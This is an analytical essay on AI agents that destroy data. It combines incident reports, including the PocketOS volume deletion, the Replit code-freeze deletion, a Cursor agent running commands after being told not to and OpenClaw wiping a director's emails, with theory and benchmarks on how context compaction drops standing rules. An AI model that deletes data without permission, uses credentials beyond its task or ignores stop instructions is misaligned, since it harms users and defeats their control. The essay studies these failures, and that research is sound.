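The PocketOS agent did something close to this. Its search for a token makes sense if its aim was to get the staging environment working. From Crane's point of view, needing a token from an unrelated file was a sign that the agent had left its assigned job. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Training that rewards finished tasks might encourage a model to press on in this way, but that explanation can't be tested against others using one incident.

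Grigorev had asked to remove only duplicates, and the September developer had told his agent to leave the originals alone. Both had said what they wanted, but the agents lacked the facts they needed to comply. Vague requests can lead to the same kind of mistake, which researchers often discuss as a problem of underspecified instructions, but vagueness was not the main problem in these two cases.

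When an instruction is underspecified, the agent is missing a fact about the user. If a manager tells the storage agent to "clear out last year's invoices" and doesn't mention that the auditors need them until June, the agent can inspect every file on the drive without finding that out, so it has to ask. The agent also has no warning that the request is vague, because both it and the manager read the request as complete.

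### When the fact changes after the check

Grigorev's agent may have been right about the state file at first. Before the archive arrived, the file could have listed only the new resources, so "destroy" would have removed only the duplicates. If so, the agent was still relying on that reasoning after the archive arrived, when it no longer held.

An agent can check a condition, miss a later change, and act as if the condition still held. Computer security calls this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In ordinary software, the gap between check and action may last a fraction of a millisecond, but an agent can read forty files and wait for its user to return before it acts. The old result is still in its prompt, with nothing to mark it as out of date.

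How much this matters depends on how quickly the fact can change. If changes come at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that a fact still holds after d hours is

P(no change) = e^(−λd)

The storage agent saw the empty folder at nine o'clock and planned to delete it at eleven. If colleagues save something there about once every 100 hours, λ is 0.01 and the chance that the folder is still empty at eleven is e^(−0.02), or about 0.980. With 10 to gain and 1,000 to lose, the break-even confidence is 0.990, and the deletion has an expected value of about −10. The agent should therefore check again at eleven, even if it was completely certain at nine. People save files in bursts and mostly during working hours, so a gap that spans a morning is riskier than the average rate suggests.

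Listing the folder again just before deleting it shortens the gap between the check and the deletion to seconds. A command that deletes the folder only if it is empty closes the gap almost entirely, because it checks and deletes in one operation. Neither would have been enough for Grigorev's agent unless it also knew which fact to recheck. The agent itself had replaced the state file, so it would have helped to ask what each of its steps had made obsolete.

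### Facts the agent had and did not use

Some agents destroy data even when they already have the decisive fact. In 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to tidy up temporary files left by other agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the agent wrote a test to check that the script would refuse to delete dangerous targets, including the user's home directory. The test correctly identified the home directory as dangerous, but its cleanup step used the same variable name for its target and deleted the directory.

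Further observation would not have helped Guillemot's agent, because its check gave the right answer and that answer had no effect on the next command. Anthropic's harness had switched to an older model partway through for safety reasons, and Tom's Hardware suggests that a stronger model might have caught the mistake. Nobody seems to have rerun the job with the stronger model, so this is a guess.

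Agents can also fail to follow direct orders. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. The AI Incident Database lists a case in which an agent from the software company Replit reportedly ran destructive commands during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the code, and lost production data.

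One way to separate the two kinds of failure is to ask whether the action would have been acceptable if the agent's assumption had been true. If the junctions had not led outside the test folder, the September script would have done its job without causing harm, so that was a failure to observe. The PocketOS deletion would have been unacceptable even if the volume had held only staging data. The loss would have been small, but the agent would still have deleted something without being asked, using a token from an unrelated file.

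By its own account, the agent also had instructions not to run destructive git commands unless the user requested them. Git manages versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover deleting a volume, though its purpose did. Crane says the project's rules and Cursor's documented instructions were both in place and both failed. In the PocketOS incident, the agent failed to observe the decisive fact and also failed to heed its instructions, so the incident is a poor example of either failure alone.

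The other two cases are harder to classify. If the harness returned nothing to show that the folder creation had gone wrong, Gemini CLI failed to observe the problem, but if an error message was in the prompt, the agent failed to heed that message. Grigorev's agent had put the old state file in place, so its history contained the event that made "destroy" dangerous. He does not say whether the agent ever read the file's contents.

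A richer folder listing or a rule to look before deleting can help an agent that is missing a fact, but neither will do much for an agent that has the fact and acts against it. In that case, a control outside the model has to stop the command.

### What a controlled test adds

An experiment is needed to measure how often the failures seen in incidents happen under known conditions. BeSafe-Bench, the safety test by Li and colleagues, gives an agent ordinary tasks in working software and counts how many it completes and how many it completes without harm. The 1,312 tasks cover four settings: websites such as a shop and a forum, a simulated Android phone, a simulated robot that plans chores, and a simulated robot arm. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the environment.

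Li and colleagues took existing tasks for these simulators and had OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrite them so that an agent might cause harm while carrying them out. The harms fall into nine categories. Neither the user nor any third party in the tests has bad intentions, so the harm has to come from the agent's own decisions. Fixed rules check the final state and the agent's steps, and GPT-5 judges whatever the rules cannot.

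The best of the 13 agents tested completed fewer than 40% of its tasks safely. In the worst case, an agent finished the task but did something unsafe along the way in 41% of runs, all of which would count as successes if only task completion were measured. Outside the phone setting, agents avoided the specified harms in fewer than 60% of runs.

These rates cannot be applied to everyday use, because every task was built to contain a hazard. GPT-5 also helped write and grade the tasks, so a blind spot in that model could affect both steps. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which a different model, GPT-4o, rated safety about as well as human experts, which is some reassurance about the grading but not about how the tasks were written.

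The scoring is also a limited measure of how agents handle missing facts because it counts only harm that occurs. An agent that deletes a folder without looking, and happens to be right, gets the same safety score as one that checked first. The test also combines cases where the agent failed to observe a fact with cases where it saw the fact but didn't take it into account. Li and colleagues found that agents were poor at protecting sensitive information, and an agent that posts a customer's address on a public page has usually seen the address. The result of under 40% therefore includes both kinds of failure, and there is no way to tell from the score how much each contributed.

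An earlier test, ToolEmu (2023), dealt with underspecified instructions more directly, but it used no real software. In its 144 tasks, a language model made up the tools' results. Li and colleagues object that such simulations are too simple and static. Simulation is a particular problem for testing hidden facts, because a simulated disk won't contain the junctions found on a real one unless the test's designer asks for them or the model generates them. It does make dangerous tools easy to test without putting real data at risk.

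An experiment could isolate the failure to check by running each task in two versions that look identical at the start. In one, the "backup" folder is a spare copy that the agent should delete. In the other, it holds live data that the agent should keep. A single read-only command is enough to find out which version it is. An agent that never runs the command can't tell the versions apart. If it deletes the folder with probability q, it destroys live data in a share q of the live versions and leaves useless copies in a share 1 − q of the others. These two error rates always add up to 100%, so more caution lowers one only by raising the other. An agent that runs the command and acts on the result can bring both rates close to zero. If an agent finds that the data is live and deletes it anyway, the log will contain both the result and the deletion, so researchers can identify this failure without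 relying on the agent's explanation.

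## When can a history be shortened without losing what matters?

The agents in the last section lacked facts they had never observed. Compaction can do as much harm by removing a fact the agent once had. But some shortening is harmless. The Tiger agent only needs to remember how many more readings have favored one side than the other, because that difference determines its belief. The belief is a sufficient statistic, so the agent can predict everything its decision depends on as well from the belief as from the whole history.

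A summary written by a language model has no such guarantee. Control theorists have worked out when a shorter record is as good as the full history, even when nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate a belief.

### Two conditions

*Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) defines an information state as a compressed history that meets two conditions. Let h be the history, a an action, R the reward, and σ the function that compresses h into z = σ(h).

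- It predicts the reward: E[R | h, a] = E[R | z, a].
- It predicts its own next value: P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a), where z′ is the compressed history after the next step.

If both conditions hold for every history and every available action, an agent that plans with z can do as well as one that remembers everything. The proof works backwards from the last step, where only the immediate reward matters and the first condition makes z as good as h. At any earlier step, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and the second condition ensures that z gives the right probabilities for what follows.

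The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a summary records how likely the "backup" folder is to be a spare copy, but not that Ana owns it. Deleting the folder now has the same expected reward whether or not the summary includes her name, and sending a message has the same immediate reward whoever receives it. But only a reply from Ana will settle whether the folder is a spare copy. Without her name, the agent can't predict what it will know after asking, so it can't tell whether asking is worthwhile.

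Truncation can easily break the conditions. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) uses a window of recent observations as its counterexample. Suppose the Tiger agent keeps only its last two readings. If the full history is "left, right", the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and opening one is worth −45. If the full history is four "left" readings and then a "right", "left" leads by three, and opening the right-hand door is worth +9.4. The window contains "left, right" in both cases, so the agent cannot tell them apart.

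An information state can also be much simpler than a belief. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a factory machine whose wear is visible only when someone stops it to inspect it. To decide when to inspect, the operator needs only the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then. Similarly, the storage agent's note that a folder was "empty at nine o'clock" preserves both the finding and its age. If a summary shortens this to "empty", the agent can no longer tell how far to trust it.

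### When the conditions hold only roughly

A summary of a long session will rarely meet either condition exactly. Subramanian and colleagues therefore define an approximate information state, for which the planner's estimate of the reward is never off by more than ε and its estimated distribution for the next z is never off by more than δ. In the version that Sinha and Mahajan give for a process without a fixed end, an agent that plans with z loses at most

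2/(1 − γ) × [ε + γδρ(V)]

compared with the best policy that uses the full history. The factor ρ(V) reflects how much a wrong prediction of z can matter. Under one common measure of distance between distributions, it is half the gap between the highest and lowest values that the planner assigns to any z. The 1/(1 − γ) appears because errors add up over the steps. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the agent could lose up to 20 points in total, even though no single reward estimate was off by more than a tenth of a point.

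Other researchers have built on this result. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) tightens an earlier version of the bound, and *AURA* (2026) applies the same two conditions to the compressed memory of robots. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a bound for agents that plan for the worst case instead of the average, though it calls its learning experiment a toy problem.

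For a language-model agent, the bound is more useful as a guide to reasoning than as a numerical guarantee. Both ε and δ are worst cases over every possible history and action, so nobody can check them for a prose summary. The bound also assumes that the agent picks the best action given z, which a language model may not do.

### A rule that the reward ignores

Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a process whose state has two components. The reward depends only on the first, and the second has no effect on how the first changes. The first component is then an information state by itself, so an agent can forget the second without losing any reward. This is usually desirable, as the storage agent, for example, doesn't need to remember who chose each folder's icon.

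But a standing rule can fit the same description. Suppose the reward counts only freed space, and the user has said "do not delete until I confirm". That rule affects neither how much space a deletion frees nor what remains on the drive afterwards, so a summary can omit it and still meet both conditions. A developer who judged summaries by how well agents then completed their tasks would not notice the omission.

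One remedy is to treat harm as a separate quantity. In a constrained process, each action has a cost C as well as a reward R, and the agent maximizes its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost within a limit d. For the user's rule, C would be 1 for each forbidden deletion and 0 otherwise, with d set to 0. A summary then has to meet a third condition:

E[C | h, a] = E[C | z, a]

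This is a natural extension of Subramanian and colleagues' definition, not part of it. A summary that omits the rule fails the third condition, even if it serves the task well.

Alternatively, the designer could include the rule in the reward, with a penalty of 100 for a forbidden deletion and a gain of 1 for a permitted one. The omission would then show up in the first condition. If two histories differ only in the rule, the same deletion is worth +1 after one and −100 after the other, so any single estimate is off by at least 50.5 for one of them, and an ε that large makes the bound useless. Either way, the omission is detectable only if someone has written the rule into the reward or the cost.

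*MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for robots that take instructions during a task. It includes the user's current rules in the hidden state and separates whether an action is valid under those rules from whether it physically succeeds. The robot never directly observes validity. Neither does the storage agent, whose tool returns "214 files removed" whether or not the user had forbidden the deletion, so the result would not alert the agent to a rule it had lost.

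### Two histories, one summary

Consider two sessions in which an agent is clearing folders from a drive, identical except that in one the user says "do not delete until I confirm". If the compactor produces the same text for both, the agent has to treat them alike. *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that when two histories have the same summary, no model, however strong, can recover the difference from the summary alone. A more careful model can help only by being careful in both sessions.

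How much a dropped rule matters depends on the stakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of sessions contain a rule forbidding deletion until the user confirms, and that the compactor always drops it. A permitted deletion gains 1 point and a forbidden one loses 100. The agent can also ask the user first, which loses 0.5, and users who set the rule are not yet ready to confirm.

| Policy | No rule (80% of sessions) | Rule (20% of sessions) | Average |
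|---|---|---|---|
| Always delete | +1 | −100 | −19.2 |
| Never delete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask, then do as told | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Remember the rule and obey it | +1 | 0 | +0.8 |

On average, always deleting gains 0.8 from permitted deletions but loses 20 through forbidden ones. Never deleting forgoes that 0.8. Asking every time beats both, but it is worth 0.5 less than remembering the rule, because the agent has to bother every user, including the one in five who had already told it the answer. If the user tolerates no forbidden deletions, the agent cannot always delete, whatever the figures are.

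An agent can only make this calculation if it knows that rules go missing. A summary with no rule in it looks exactly like a summary of a session that never had one, and an agent that takes it at face value will delete. Suppose instead that the compactor sometimes keeps the rule. Its retention is the share of standing rules still present after compaction. With 90% retention, a session whose summary contains no rule still has a probability of

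(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

of having had one. Deleting without asking is then worth about −1.5, and asking is worth about +0.5. For deleting at once to match asking, the chance of a lost rule would have to fall to 0.5%, which requires a retention of about 98%. Several experiments have measured retention in real compactors, and the next section covers them.

### Compaction as a one-way message

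Sinha and Mahajan point out that when the compressed history is not an information state, even a single agent faces the kind of problem that control theorists study for teams. The agent before compaction and the agent after it are like two colleagues who share only a note. Computer scientists have long studied the minimum length of such a note, and Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) apply those results to agents in *Context Compaction Theory*.

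They describe compaction as two games. In both, an adversary representing the agent's future needs first fixes a set of items, such as error messages, design decisions or instructions. In the Context Selection Game, each item has a size, and the compactor chooses a subset that fits within a budget B. A question then arrives, and the chosen items are scored from 0 to 1 on how well they answer it. Truncation and clearing old tool results are examples. In the Context Generation Game, the compactor may write any message of length B or less, and an interpreter answers the question from that message. Summarisation is an example, with the agent's model as the interpreter. The compactor may have information about which questions are likely, but it has to finish before the question arrives.

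The main theorem links the second game to a standard problem in which Alice holds some data, Bob holds a question about it, and Alice can send Bob one message, but Bob can't reply. For any permitted error rate, the shortest summary that works is exactly as long as the shortest message that works. The proof is short because both problems use the same two functions, one that turns data into a message and one that turns a message and a question into an answer. The theorem holds whether questions are drawn from a known distribution or chosen to be as hard as possible, provided that whoever chooses them hasn't seen the summary.

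Tirmazi and colleagues also show that writing a new message can take less space than keeping a selection of the original items. Suppose there are n possible items, each log₂ n bits long, and the agent must later state exactly which ones it saw. A new message can be a checklist with one bit per item, which takes n bits. A selection needs room for every item, because the agent may have seen them all, and that takes n log₂ n bits. For 1,024 folders, the checklist takes 1,024 bits and the selection needs room for 10,240.

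For other questions, no clever encoding helps much. Suppose a coding agent lists the outside packages that a program uses, and the user later asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. The security list could contain just one package, and it could be any package, so the summary must preserve whether the program uses each possible package. That is enough information to reconstruct the agent's list exactly. For 500 packages out of about four million, their formula gives a minimum of roughly 6,500 bits. Storing the 500 as plain 22-bit numbers takes 11,000 bits.

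Even a small error rate can make the summary unreliable. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set that never misses a member but sometimes reports a nonmember as one. Suppose the filter does this for 1% of nonmembers, and the agent uses it to check a user's list of 200 packages, none of which the program uses. The agent will wrongly flag at least one package about 87% of the time.

### A test on a commercial compactor

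The theorem gives a standard for judging real compactors, and Tirmazi and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the model's context. In the compaction prompt, they said the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address had been on the list. After compaction, they asked 200 such questions, half of them about addresses on the list, and repeated the test with three random samples.

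After compaction, the error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. With the full list in context, the error rate was 2%, so compaction caused the loss. The summaries mostly described the kinds of addresses on the list. They were about 14,000 bits long, which is less than one bit per address. At that length, even the best possible method would have been wrong about 26% of the time, and a Bloom filter about a third of the time. But the prompt set no length limit, so the model could have written more.

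The summaries also included advice on how to guess, and the resulting errors varied between runs. In one run, the model wrongly accepted only 4% of the addresses that had not been on the list, but it missed 97% of those that had. In another, it wrongly accepted 48% of the addresses that had not been on the list. The first pattern would be much more dangerous for an agent deciding whether a folder is on a protected list, because the agent would miss nearly all the protected folders.

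Tirmazi and colleagues stress that their result covers one service and one type of question. Remembering 15,000 arbitrary strings is also far from what most agents need. But the result shows that telling a compactor what the summary is for doesn't ensure that the summary is adequate for that purpose.

### Where real harnesses differ from the games

The games cover a single compaction, but a long session may contain many. Each later compaction works from the previous summary and can't restore what that summary left out, so the minimum lengths still hold. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open the question of how quickly errors grow over repeated compactions.

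In the games, the agent must also answer from the summary alone. A real agent can often reread a file, and many harnesses store the full transcript even though the model no longer sees it. An agent that looks things up can therefore work with a summary shorter than the theoretical minimum. But the theory also allows any interpreter, including one that decodes a Bloom filter perfectly. It is unknown whether a language model could do that reliably from raw bits in its prompt, so a summary that is long enough in theory may be too short in practice.

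For safety, the least realistic assumption in the games is that the question doesn't depend on the summary. Someone always asks it, whatever the summary leaves out. In a real session, the agent uses the summary to decide what to do next, so the summary influences which questions come up. If it no longer mentions that the user wanted to confirm deletions, the agent has little reason to check for confirmation and may delete a folder without asking.

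### Choosing before the need is known

All of these results arise because the compactor selects what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need. The obvious alternative is to keep the full history and write a fresh summary for each step once its needs are clear. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarizing a history of 800,000 tokens in 100,000 tokens, using Claude Fable 5 at its mid-2026 price and speed, would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time.

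Chai and colleagues propose KVMEM, a system that delays the choice of what to keep in context and takes less computation. It stores the internal data the model computed when it first read the old text. Before each step, it brings back the blocks that seem most relevant, without processing them again. On a test of long software tasks, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters succeeded 48.4% of the time with KVMEM, against 43.8% with compaction alone. That comparison doesn't measure whether the model obeyed rules. The selected blocks still have to fit in the context window, and a rule returns only if the system ranks it as relevant. A request to wait for confirmation might rank low while the agent is looking through old archives.

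Standing rules should be easier to preserve than web addresses or package lists. Nobody can predict which of 15,000 addresses will matter, but a user who says "do not delete until I confirm" has already identified the actions the rule applies to. Rules are also short. One bit is enough to distinguish the two sessions above, and the full sentence takes only a few tokens. No theorem implies that a compactor must drop the rule. A harness can also pin it, which means storing it outside the compacted text and reinserting it after each compaction, so that its survival doesn't depend on the compactor.

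## How often do summaries drop the rules an agent was given?

Compactors often leave out short rules, even though these would take up very little of a summary. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her main email inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 emails. Willison (2026), who writes a software weblog, describes a screenshot in which the agent runs one command after another, including a "nuclear option" to trash everything older than 15 February that isn't on its keep list, while Yue asks what it is doing. She could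 not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

Yue's own explanation, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), is compaction. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent then lost the instruction to wait, the Daily Star reports in *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This fits the timing, since the agent went wrong only when it moved to a bigger inbox. But Yue had not ruled out another cause. When another user suggested that she had also told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted every such instruction she could find and might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

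Someone would have to read the summary to know whether it dropped the instruction. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop, because those messages came later. The harness may have held them until the model finished its turn, but that is a guess.

### The same inbox in an experiment

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compaction can cause this kind of failure, using a similar inbox of 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens. The researchers told an agent based on OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. A scripted user then said only things like "keep going" and never approved a deletion. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it once with OpenClaw's summarisation prompt.

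The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the rule. In one session, the summary also misstated the request for suggestions as a task to delete promotional and spam emails. When the user said to continue, the agent deleted ten emails.

The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The compactor omitted it in the other 75, even though OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%).

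The sample is effectively smaller than the number of runs suggests, because Wang and colleagues ran 20 sessions up to the point of compaction and then continued each one five times from the same summary, with a different phrase for "keep going" each time. Zero deletions in 20 independent sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. They also had no sessions that continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so the agent might have started deleting even without it. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because of the gap between 37% and 8% and because deletions fell to 13 sessions when the user restated the rule after compaction.

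### Which rules and which compactors

To measure retention more broadly, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing rules, three for each of five types.

| Type | What the rule limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails but never send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass to a tool | Keep my phone number out of files and forms |
| Process | How it arrives at an answer | Search the web before answering |
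| Preference | Which of several acceptable options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of its replies | Use bullet points only |

Many of these rules could be lost with little harm beyond annoying the user. One of the action rules tells the agent not to ask for confirmation, so an agent that lost it would become more careful. A retention figure averaged over all 15 therefore measures how well compactors keep instructions in general, and only partly measures safety.

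Wang and colleagues took 50 long histories from each of three sources and added each rule to the first user message. Each chat history combined about 128 separate conversations with ChatGPT, each tool-use history combined about seven agent sessions, and each research history was a single long task. A compactor then shortened each history, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the result still stated the rule. Its judgments matched a human's on all 50 examples compared, and a second model's on 98.5% of 1,985 examples.

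The table shows how often each compactor kept the rule. The general prompt, which Anthropic publishes, is a request for anything that would help the agent continue the task.

| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes individual tokens) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, general prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
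| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17% that Wang and colleagues report is the average of these 24 figures, and it depends heavily on which compactors they included. Without the two that don't write summaries, the average rises to 23%. For GPT-5.4-mini alone it is 50%, although they tested that model on longer histories of 220,000 tokens and on fewer cases.

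How many rules survive depends as much on the history as on the model. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of rules in the research histories and under 7% in the chats. In a chat history, the rule appears once, followed by hundreds of messages about other things. A compactor could easily treat it as part of a finished conversation, even though it began with "For the rest of this session".

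Retention also falls as histories get longer. Among the openly available models, the best retention on tool-use histories was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. The summaries stayed almost the same length, so at 100,000 tokens the average history was 182 times as long as its summary. When a history is longer, more material has to fit into the same few hundred tokens, which leaves less room for each rule.

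A rule given early in the history tends to be further from the compactor's instructions, which come at the end. With OpenClaw's prompt and tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. When Wang and colleagues halved the length of the histories, these figures rose to 59%, 70% and 81%. Retention barely changed for rules in the last message, which are no closer to the compactor's instructions in a shorter history.

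Wording makes a smaller difference. With the general prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9% of rules that had no introduction. It kept 22% of rules introduced with "This is an important constraint", 18.5% of those introduced with "For the rest of this session", and 24% of those with both phrases. Of the five types of rule, process rules were kept least often and preferences tended to be kept most often. Among the six compactors tested at 100,000 tokens, the highest average for any type was 36%.

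Wang and colleagues then checked what the agent did after compaction by asking it to choose between two responses, one of which broke the rule. They define effective retention as

ER = (c_comp − c_none) / (c_top − c_none)

where c_comp is compliance after compaction, c_none is compliance if the user never gave the rule, and c_top is compliance if the rule appears right before the question. For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt on tool-use histories, these were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%, so ER was about 0.28. Compaction had removed almost three-quarters of the rule's effect on the agent's choices. In a smaller test of six rules, where the agent wrote its own replies and tool calls, it complied in 32% of cases after compaction.

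A rule planted in an unrelated history may be easier to lose than one that belongs there. Wang and colleagues therefore also collected 126 rules that people had written in GitHub issues, which are requests to fix or change a program, along with the histories of coding agents that worked on those issues. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of these rules. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, a much larger share than for planted rules, because agents sometimes restated a rule while they worked.

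After compaction, however, the model still picked the response that respected the rule in 80% to 86% of these cases, so an agent can lose most of its rules and still behave as though it had them. One of the rules says to ignore error messages about tracing data, which a programmer might do anyway. The work described in a summary can also reflect a rule that the summary doesn't state. Since every history came from an agent that had been following the rules, Wang and colleagues couldn't measure how the model would have answered if the agent had never been given them.

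### What happens over several rounds

*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) tested repeated compaction on 20 sets of instructions that developers had written for agents and published on GitHub. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compacted each set using the prompt from Claude Code's compaction command, halving the length in each round. The model was told to keep every safety rule word for word, but 53% of the rules remained after one round and 10% after five.

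Halving the text five times leaves about 3% of its original length. The compactor kept 10% of the rules over those five rounds, an average of about 63% of the remaining rules per round (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10). It kept a smaller share than this in the first round, and lost about a third of the remaining rules in each later round. Compressing the text to a tenth of its length in a single step kept 24% of the rules.

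The results from Zerhoudi and colleagues may exaggerate the loss. They cut any summary that exceeded the target length before scoring it, so a rule near the end could count as lost even if the compactor had included it. They also used a classifier to decide which lines were safety rules. The texts they tested consist largely of instructions, so they contain less padding to remove than an agent's history, where most of the tokens may be old tool results.

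Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied repeated compaction in agents doing long tasks. In ProgramBench, one of their three benchmarks, an agent has to rebuild a command-line program from scratch, given the documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules against cheating, which forbid copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work that isn't original.

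The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules out of three, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The compaction prompt contained an instruction to include constraints that should persist.

Salle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per compaction, while GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The two OpenAI models usually compacted more often, so they probably produced most of the later summaries, and this change in the mix of models may explain part of the rise over time from 0.92 to 2.65. A language model judged which rules were missing, and a person who labelled 110 summaries without seeing its judgments mostly agreed with it. When they disagreed, the language model had usually marked a rule as present that the person marked as missing, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

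The loss had little effect on most of the agents' scores. Salle and colleagues triggered compaction at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex's scores were also flat on ProgramBench. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning research, it scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction, compared with about 0.60 when compaction came at 260,000 tokens or later.

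According to Salle and colleagues, this happens because an agent that forgets what it has built can reread its own files, but the rules against cheating were only in the first message. This is an example from a real benchmark of the problem that arises when the reward ignores a rule.

### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Salle and colleagues also studied compaction in 44 real coding sessions between people and Claude Code. They used a model to list the requirements that the user had stated and that still applied when compaction occurred. Of these 269 requirements, 81% survived in the next summary. This figure and the 17% that Wang and colleagues found measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

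More than a third of the 269 requirements described software features the user wanted. Wang and colleagues leave such requests out because they define a side constraint as something one could remove without changing the goal of the task. The compactor lost only 6.2% of the features, which the agent needs in order to continue the work. It lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of exclusions, such as "don't touch X". It therefore kept about 64% of the instructions most like standing rules, still well above 17%.

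The rest of the gap probably has several causes. In the real sessions, the rules concerned the work at hand, and the user might have given them at any point, including just before compaction. Wang and colleagues put most of theirs at the start of a 100,000-token history on another subject. Most of their compactors were also smaller than the models people use with Claude Code. Their judge was told to be strict, while the judge in the real sessions counted a rule as kept if the summary "clearly implies" it. With a second judge from a different company, the overall loss in the real sessions was 24.5% instead of 19%.

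In the earlier example of the storage agent and the confirmation rule, the compactor had to keep about 98% of such rules for deleting without asking to be as good as asking. If it kept 81%, deleting without asking when the summary contained no rule would be worth about −3.6. In the table above, only GPT-5.4-mini reached 98%, and only with one prompt and one kind of history.

### From a lost rule to a broken one

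An agent that has lost a rule breaks it only if the occasion arises and it then does what the rule forbade. Let o be the chance that an occasion arises and r the retention. Let v₁ be the chance that the agent breaks the rule on such an occasion if the summary kept it, and v₀ the chance if the summary omitted it. Then, if the occasion is equally likely in both cases,

P(violation) = o × [r × v₁ + (1 − r) × v₀]

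In the inbox experiment, every session gave the agent a chance to delete emails, so o was 1. With r = 0.25, v₁ = 0.08 and v₀ = 0.37, the formula gives the observed 30%.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) also gives the agent an occasion to break its rule in every test. The agent receives the rule, does some harmless work, and then gets a request that it can fulfil only by breaking the rule. For example, the rule might forbid emails to anyone outside the company, and the request might be to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks whether the agent's tool call broke the rule, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Chen tested nine rules and seven models, and each model wrote its own summaries.

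| Model | Never given the rule | Rule in full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The experiment's 1,323 episodes covered seven conditions, so the 30% is based on only 189 of them. Each model's figure comes from 27 episodes, three for each rule. DeepSeek broke rules in 16 episodes after compaction, compared with 10 when it had never received them. Chen suggests that a summary can make the forbidden request look like a normal part of the job, but the difference could easily be chance.

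The agent never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where it survived compaction, but broke it in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. These figures include episodes in which Chen deliberately tried to get the rule removed. In 81 episodes with ordinary compaction, the agent committed no violations in the 18 where the rule survived and broke it in 40% of the other 63. With r = 18/81, v₁ = 0 and v₀ = 0.40, the formula gives an overall violation rate of 31%.

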